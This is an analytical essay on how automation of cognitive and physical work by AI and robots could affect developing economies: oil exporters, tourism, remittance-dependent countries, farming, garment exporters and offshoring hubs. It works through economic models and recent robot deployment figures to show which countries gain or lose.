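Cheap energy is only a small advantage in selling computing. Electricity makes up 6% of the costs in the example, so even free electricity would barely lower the price. Supplying it quickly may matter more. The IEA reports that American developers are planning their own gas-fired power stations because grid connections take so long, and that a reliable supply requires them to build 30–70% more generating capacity than the data centre uses. A Gulf state that can connect a large data centre within a year or two could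 charge extra for the speed.

Gulf states also need American permission to import the most advanced chips, and the IEA notes that data centres have become targets in conflict zones. Computing is unlikely to replace oil income soon. According to 金融界, fewer than 100 large AI projects around the world would together need 50 gigawatts. Even if Saudi Arabia hosted and owned all of them, it would earn about $175 billion a year at the rates in the example, less than the roughly $200 billion a year its oil exports have earned recently.

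### Tourism

A tourist who spends a week in the Maldives buys a service export, just as an American bank does when it hires programmers in Bangalore. But people on the island have to clean the room, cook the meals and run the boat. AI could take bookings, answer guests' questions and do the accounts, which would save the hotel some money without replacing its main product.

The customers' incomes are less secure. People cut back on holidays more than on food when they have less money, and many people who can afford to fly to a distant beach have office jobs. Suppose spending on holidays changes by 1.5% for every 1% change in income, and a resort gets 60% of its revenue from office workers and the rest from other workers. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, office workers lose jobs and pay while other workers' wages rise by about a third.

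If the unemployed stop travelling, the resort's revenue still rises by about 1%, because builders and electricians travel more. If office workers had provided 80% of the resort's revenue, that revenue would fall by about 16%.

This calculation leaves out the owners of capital, who gain most in that scenario. Luxury resorts might therefore do well while cheaper ones that depend on middle-class families struggle. Hotels that rely on business travellers could also lose guests if companies employ fewer consultants and managers.

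Tourism countries could keep more of what guests pay. Suppose a guest pays $1,000 for a room and a foreign booking website takes $150 as commission. If the guest's AI agent books directly with the hotel, the hotel keeps the $150. But the company that runs the agent could charge its own commission, and if most guests used the same agent, the hotel would have little choice but to pay.

### Money sent home by migrants

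Nepal, Tajikistan and several Central American countries receive a large part of their income from citizens who work abroad. Murugan and colleagues argue that this makes them more exposed to AI than their domestic jobs alone would. In 2024, Tajikistan received $6.8 billion in remittances, equal to 47.9% of GDP. Remittances from Russia alone equal about 37% of GDP. Tajikistan has an exposure score of 0.222, compared with 0.298 for Russia and 0.333 for Germany, another important source of remittances.

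When Murugan and colleagues account for remittances, Tajikistan's exposure score rises to 0.300, which moves the country from the bottom quarter to about the top quarter. The new score seems to be the average exposure of the countries the money comes from, not the exposure of Tajikistan's whole income. Weighting remittances at 48% and domestic jobs at 52% would give a score of only about 0.26.

Honduras, Guatemala and El Salvador have exposure scores between 0.23 and 0.25, but each receives remittances worth about 25% of GDP, and more than 80% of those remittances come from the United States, which has a score of 0.323. Including remittances raises the scores of 18 of the 19 countries where remittances exceed 10% of GDP.

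The figures for where remittances come from are rough. They date from 2021, and the World Bank estimates them largely from where migrants live, because few countries record each transfer.

A bigger problem is that the score uses the average job in the host country, not the jobs that migrants do. Russia's average includes accountants and programmers, but many Tajiks in Russia work on building sites. Many Central Americans in the United States build houses, clean, cook or look after children and old people. Cognitive-only automation would leave this work to people and could raise its pay, so remittances could grow even as the host country's office workers lost their jobs. (Migrants with office jobs, such as Indian programmers in California, are an exception.)

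Small changes in migrants' pay can have a large effect on what they send home. A builder who earns $2,000 a month and needs $1,500 for rent and food can send $500. If his living costs stay the same, a 10% rise in pay lets him send $700, or 40% more, while a 10% fall leaves him only $300 to send.

Migrants' pay could fall if former office workers compete for their jobs, or if families who have lost an office salary can no longer afford a cleaner or a nanny. Governments could also respond to unemployment by letting in fewer migrants or sending some home. If remittances were worth 25% of a country's GDP and a fifth of its migrants had to return, it would lose income worth 5% of GDP and have more people looking for work. For countries like Honduras, American immigration policy may therefore matter more than what AI can do.

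### Farming economies

Farmers would lose little directly if AI automated cognitive work. In Mozambique, Murugan and colleagues report, 73% of workers are in farming and only 5% have white-collar jobs. The country's exposure score of 0.162 is half that of the United States. Even if AI took over all of Mozambique's office work, most families would still earn their living from farming.

These economies could also gain from advice that they could not afford before. In many poor countries, few farmers ever see a human adviser. With AI, a farmer whose maize leaves are turning yellow could photograph them with a phone and ask whether the cause is a pest, a disease or a lack of nitrogen. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest that using AI in farming and services could be part of a new development strategy for countries that can no longer rely on factory exports.

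Suppose good advice raises a farmer's harvest by 10%, farming produces 25% of GDP, and the farmers who get the advice grow a fifth of the country's crops. GDP then rises by 0.5%, which is a useful gain for a poor country but far too small to make it rich.

Few farmers may get the advice at first, because many have no internet access. Those who get it may be unable to follow it, for example because they cannot afford the fertiliser their maize needs or have no water to irrigate with during a forecast drought. Cheap advice is therefore worth most where farmers also have access to seeds, fertiliser, irrigation and credit.

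Farmers' gain also depends on what they grow. If coffee growers everywhere used AI to increase their harvests by 10%, and the price elasticity of demand for coffee were 0.5, the price would fall by about 17% and their total revenue by 9%. A family that grows maize for its own meals would have 10% more to eat from the same increase in harvest.

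## How does the ranking change if robots do physical work too?

If AI automates only cognitive work, countries that sell physical labour such as sewing, building or cleaning are protected, because people still have to do that work. They would lose this protection if robots could do it too. Economists at the IMF have modelled what might happen then, using "robot" to mean any technology that replaces labour, including software.

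### A rich country, a poor country and robots

Alonso, Berg and colleagues (2020), in *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?*, describe two countries that make the same product. Let K be traditional capital, such as buildings and ordinary machines, and let H be the work that people and robots do between them. Output is:

Y = A × K^0.35 × H^0.65

Within H, robots can replace people with an elasticity of substitution of σ. The countries differ only in A, their general level of productivity, which gives the rich one 15 times the GDP per person of the poor one. Firms buy robots to save on wages, so robots are more common where wages are high:

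Robots per worker (rich ÷ poor) = (wage in rich country ÷ wage in poor country)^σ

If σ is 3, the paper's formulas imply that the rich country has wages about 14 times higher than the poor country's and about 2,800 times as many robots per worker. Robots account for 4% of national income in the rich country but only about 0.02% in the poor one.

If robots become twice as productive in both countries, long-run GDP rises by about 39% in the rich country and, by the same formulas, by only about 0.15% in the poor one. The poor country gains little because it hardly uses robots. This is the model's *share-in-production channel*, and it depends on σ. If σ were 1, robots would earn the same share of income in both countries, and both would grow equally.

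Among 43 countries in 2010, those with 1% higher wages had about 1.65% more robots per factory worker. This is consistent with σ above 1, but rich countries may also have more robots because they have more car factories.

The second channel is *capital flows*. Better robots make investment more profitable, mostly in the rich country, so savers in the poor country lend abroad instead of investing at home. If σ is 3, the poor country's stock of traditional capital shrinks for years and its GDP falls for a while. Wages drop in both countries at first but take longer to recover in the poor one.

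If the poor country stops money from leaving, it avoids most of this slump. But it also gives up nearly all of its long-run gain in consumption, because that gain comes from owning a share of the rich country's robots.

### If robots replace only unskilled workers

The third channel, *terms of trade*, needs a model with two products and two kinds of worker. In this version, 30% of workers in the rich country are skilled, compared with 2% in the poor one. Robots replace unskilled workers and make skilled ones more valuable. The poor country makes only the product that needs less skill.

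When robots improve, unskilled wages fall, and so does the price of the product the poor country exports. The poor country then earns less from its exports and has less reason to invest. If σ is high enough, its GDP falls permanently, even though everybody still has a job. The rich country also uses its own robots to make more of the same product. American robots seem to have reduced exports from Mexico in a similar way. The *Journal of Monetary Economics* version of *Will the AI revolution cause a great divergence?* (Alonso, Berg and colleagues, 2022) reaches the same conclusion.

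Alonso and colleagues mention in a footnote that this price effect would reverse if robots replaced skilled workers instead. The product that needs less skill would then become more expensive, and the poor country's terms of trade would improve. That scenario seems very similar to cognitive-only automation, but the comparison is an inference, not a result of the paper.

The comparison is also imperfect because surgeons are skilled but do physical work, while many call-centre jobs are cognitive but need no degree. The Philippines counts as poor in the model, but it sells cognitive work, which would become cheaper. The other two channels would probably still favour rich countries, which have more skilled work to automate and more profitable places to invest. A garment exporter could therefore gain from cognitive-only automation and still fall further behind rich countries.

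### When low wages stop being an advantage

Korinek and Stiglitz reach a similar result with a simpler equation, in which capital K and labour L produce everything the world consumes:

Y = K^α × L^(1 − α)

Workers earn a share 1 − α of world income. Suppose there are 4 units of capital for every unit of labour, and automation raises α from 0.4 to 0.6. World output grows by 32%, but workers' share falls from 60% to 40%, so their total income falls by 12%. A country that has only labour to sell also loses 12%. Korinek and Stiglitz give the example of a poor country that exports textiles and imports food. If its people were already close to subsistence, a loss like this could leave some without enough to eat.

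Over time, high profits lead people to build more machines, which can raise wages again. But a robot that can do everything a worker does sets a ceiling on the worker's wage.

Wages in Bangladesh are still some way below that ceiling. Singsit (2026) reports in *Bangladesh hikes garment minimum wage by 36%, falling short of demands* that the monthly minimum for new garment workers has risen from 12,500 to 17,000 taka ($136), or about 65 cents an hour for a 208-hour month. Binder (2026) calculates in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that a $30,000 robot working around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks if it replaced a worker who costs $30 an hour. At 65 cents an hour, it would take more than five years, compared with seven at the old minimum wage.

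Low wages therefore make robots a poor investment inside Bangladesh, but foreign factories that use robots can still take its customers. Suppose a sewing robot in an American factory costs $2 an hour, including power and repairs, which is three times as much as a Bangladeshi worker, and both take 20 minutes to sew a shirt. The sewing then costs 67 cents in the United States and 22 cents in Bangladesh. But a 20% US tariff adds $1.20 to a $6 shirt from Bangladesh. If everything else costs the same, the American shirt is 75 cents cheaper.

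Bangladesh could keep its customers in countries without tariffs, at least at first. But if robots cost $2 an hour everywhere, its sewing wages could roughly triple and then rise no further. A country that hoped to move from making clothes to better-paid work, as South Korea did, might be unable to.

### Whose position reverses?

Garment-exporting countries go from a small gain under cognitive-only automation to a large loss under full automation, because their main advantage is cheap labour and they have few other exports. Women may lose most. The Daily Star's *Women built the RMG might. Now they are losing ground* reports that women's share of Bangladesh's garment workforce has already fallen from 80% to below 55%, and lists automation as one of several causes.

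Countries that send workers abroad also go from gaining to losing. Cognitive-only automation could raise a Tajik builder's pay in Moscow, but bricklaying robots would lower it. The builder in the earlier example needed three quarters of his monthly pay for rent and food, so a 25% pay cut would leave him nothing to send home. Alonso and colleagues note that migration from poor to rich countries could reduce the divergence in their model, but rich countries might admit fewer migrants if robots did the same jobs.

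Migrants would probably keep their jobs longer than garment workers, because robots can work more easily in factories than on building sites or in private homes. A sewing line changes little from day to day, while a carer faces a different kitchen, staircase and patient at each address.

Offshoring hubs lose if AI automates only cognitive work, and they lose more if robots do physical work too. A Filipino call-centre worker who lost a job to AI could no longer expect to find one in an electronics factory or as a ship's cook. Economists who hope that displaced office workers will move into physical work are assuming that physical work will be automated late enough for people to retrain first.

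Tourism economies are in between. Robots could clean rooms and carry luggage, but guests would still pay for the beach. The Maldives might therefore earn as much as before, with more of the money going to hotel owners and less to staff. Some guests would also pay extra for human service.

Resource exporters keep their advantage. Their mines and oil fields employ few people, so replacing those workers changes little, and more machines require more metal and energy. Farming countries are harder to rank, because a family that owns its land could still eat what it grows, but labourers on other people's plantations would lose their wages.

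The effect on manufacturing economies would depend mainly on whether they make robots or supply labor. South Korea, Germany, Japan and China could sell robots and robot parts to other countries. Vietnam's assembly plants would be at risk unless Vietnam became a cheap place to run robots.

### What stays scarce

If firms can build robots to do physical work, land, minerals, energy and the robots themselves would become the main sources of income. Bricklayers and other skilled manual workers would no longer be scarce.

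Binder, who works at the funder Coefficient Giving, thinks minerals would hardly slow growth. Mining is only about 1% of US output, so even a large rise in its costs would have little effect on the rest of the economy, though higher mineral prices could bring exporters a windfall. Binder expects only oil to run short, once the economy has grown severalfold. That would help oil exporters, who had the least to gain among resource exporters when AI automated only cognitive work. But their windfall might be brief if buyers switched to solar panels, batteries and nuclear power.

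Unlike oil or copper, robots can belong to people in any country. In the example based on Korinek and Stiglitz's equation, a country breaks even if its people own about 18% as much capital per worker as the world average. That threshold is fairly low, but many poor countries would fall below it. The poor country in Alonso and colleagues' model starts with traditional capital worth about an eighth of the average for the two countries.

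A government could try to meet the threshold by buying shares in foreign robot makers. This is easier for Saudi Arabia, which already has large savings, than for Bangladesh, where people would have to consume less for years to pay for the shares.

National ownership also doesn't guarantee that ordinary people benefit. Binder warns that governments which no longer need their people as taxpayers or soldiers could ignore them, as some oil-rich governments already do.

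### Robots in late 2026

Factories around the world had 5 million industrial robots in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier. Most are mechanical arms that repeat a few movements. The table shows where companies installed new ones, with approximate figures from the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*.

| Country | Robots installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 | Share of world total |
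|---|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% | 59% |
| United States | 38,500 | +12% | 6% |
| Japan | 36,200 | −19% | 6% |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% | 5% |
| Germany | 25,000 | −8% | 4% |
| India | 10,500 | +15% | 2% |
| Mexico | 5,200 | −7% | 1% |

China's lead doesn't fit Alonso and colleagues' model very well, because its wages are far below American ones. It has 166 robots per 10,000 factory workers, fewer than the richest manufacturers, such as Japan (446), Germany (449) and South Korea (1,220), according to The Robot Report. But China is catching up quickly, and Chinese companies supplied 55% of the robots installed there in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). A middle-income country can evidently avoid the model's first channel if it has a big industrial base and a government that promotes robots, but a small country that only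 sews clothes has neither.

Humanoid robots, which have arms and usually legs, are meant to do a wider range of jobs. Estimates of worldwide shipments in the first half of 2026 vary. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) includes estimates of 19,100 and 22,000, while *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (Gasgoo, 2026) gives nearly 25,000. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (Liao, 2026) reports that a Chinese industry group counted more than 40,000 from China alone. The counts probably use different definitions of a humanoid or a shipment, but China is far ahead in all of them.

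Many of these robots don't do factory work. More than 300 perform and give tours at a Chinese theme park, and another 100 guide shoppers around stores. Most of the robots in factories are being tested. BMW says the humanoids it is testing in South Carolina are still slower than people (Carscoops, *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster*, 2026). Ben Armstrong, who studies manufacturing at MIT, says a humanoid can be a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem", because simpler machines already do many repetitive jobs.

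Homes are harder for robots. The American company Figure tested its humanoids in 30 homes they had never seen, on tasks such as folding towels and making beds. Salvador (2026) reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that the robots completed 56% of the trials, compared with 9% without training on Figure's data about human behaviour. That is rapid progress, but few households would accept a robot that fails to finish almost half its jobs.

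The trials that matter most for Bangladesh are in Chinese clothing factories. Robots made by Aitu pick up pieces of cloth, separate them and line them up for sewing. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) reports that they separate the pieces correctly 97% of the time, for one type of garment and fabric. If a shirt needed 20 such steps, a robot with that success rate would complete them all without a mistake only 54% of the time, so somebody would still have to stand nearby.

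Aitu estimates that a robot pays for itself in about 18 months at Chinese wages. Its general manager says that far more garment workers leave the industry each year than robots replace. As Chinese workers retired, some of their work would normally have moved to poorer countries like Bangladesh or Ethiopia. Robots could let China keep that work, which would be bad for them.

### How long could the gap last?

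Binder argues that the gap between automating cognitive work and automating physical work would be short, because an AI system that could do every remote job could also control a robot. Remote work includes animation and mechanical engineering, which require an understanding of how objects move. People have also used remote-controlled machines for decades to handle radioactive material, build structures under water and perform surgery. These machines can do skilled work, but each one needs a human operator. If AI replaced the operators, it would be worth building far more of the machines.

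He then estimates how fast an economy without human workers could grow. US government tables record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and what machines and buildings each one uses. He adds robots and chips to these inputs in place of workers. Output would double about once a year if the economy reinvested everything it produced, and every 20 months if it reinvested half. Today's economy can't grow this fast because there would be nobody to staff the new factories.

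A few tasks that only people can do would not stop this growth at first. If one task in 20 still needed a person, workers from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before a shortage of workers limited it.

The calculation assumes AI that can already do all cognitive work and control robots well. It doesn't show when such AI will arrive, and Binder says current systems are not close. Even if it arrived today, he expects total output would take several years to double, because robots and the machine tools that make them are scarce. Electricity generation would take about four years to double.

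Control may not be the only problem. Xinhua's report describes dust and reflections that confuse a robot's cameras, parts that overheat or wear out during long shifts, and a lack of shared safety standards, which makes each installation more expensive. A robot that has learned to handle cotton may fail with silk. Companies can train AI on existing text, but somebody has to collect data on how cloth feels and folds.

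Price is another obstacle. Binder's $30,000 robot price depends on factories making as many humanoids as cars. In 2025 the Chinese company UBTECH sold 1,079 full-size humanoids for about 820 million yuan, according to Liao's figures. That is roughly 760,000 yuan (more than $100,000) each, including services. At that price, a robot replacing workers on Bangladesh's minimum wage would take well over 15 years to pay for itself, even if it worked around the clock.

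Industry forecasts give a rough idea of the timing. Aitu's general manager expects robots that combine several tasks to spread between 2028 and 2030. The International Federation of Robotics' *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* forecasts wide use of AI in ordinary industrial robots within five to ten years. Gasgoo cites a projection of more than 750,000 humanoid shipments in 2030, which would require shipments to nearly double every year until then. Few products keep doubling for much longer than that, but if humanoid shipments did, companies would ship about 95 million from 2030 through 2036, enough to transform many industries.

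Ordinary industrial robots are spreading much more slowly. At 9% growth a year, their number doubles every eight years, and the federation expects yearly installations to reach 806,000 in 2029.

Based on these figures, a gap of roughly five to fifteen years seems more likely than one of two years or forty. The gap would end at different times for different work, perhaps first for electronics assembly, then sewing, then building and care. Cognitive AI could shorten it by designing better robots and training them in simulation, but it can't speed up some physical steps, such as waiting for a factory's concrete to set.

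### Why a short gap makes factories risky

A country that loses call-centre work might want to build clothing factories. Suppose a factory costs $10 million, takes a year to build and then earns $1.5 million a year. Counting from the start of construction, the owner recovers the money after almost eight years. If robots abroad put the factory out of business after six, it will have earned only $7.5 million, and the owner will lose $2.5 million minus the resale value of the sewing machines.

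If investors think this is likely, they may refuse to build factories, and the country loses the jobs years before any robot can do them. Borrowing could also become more expensive. In Alonso and colleagues' model, interest rates rise while rich countries build up their stock of robots, so a factory in a poor country has to earn more to be worth building.

But owning a factory could be very profitable during the gap. Binder expects the early stage of a robot boom to raise the prices of physical goods and draw more people into factories. If the clothing factory earned $2.5 million a year instead of $1.5 million, it would recover its cost in four years of operation and make a profit before it closed. Such a rise in earnings is more plausible for a plant that makes motors or cables than for one that makes shirts, because robot builders need those parts.

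A government might also want a factory that a private investor would reject. A plant that employs 1,000 people at $136 a month pays about $1.6 million a year in wages. If those workers would otherwise earn half as much, they gain about $4 million over five years, more than the owner's loss of $2.5 million. A subsidy could then make sense for the country, although the government would still have to help the workers find other jobs when the factory closed.

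Power stations, roads and ports take longer to pay for themselves than sewing lines, but they are safer investments because factories will need them just as much if robots replace the workers.
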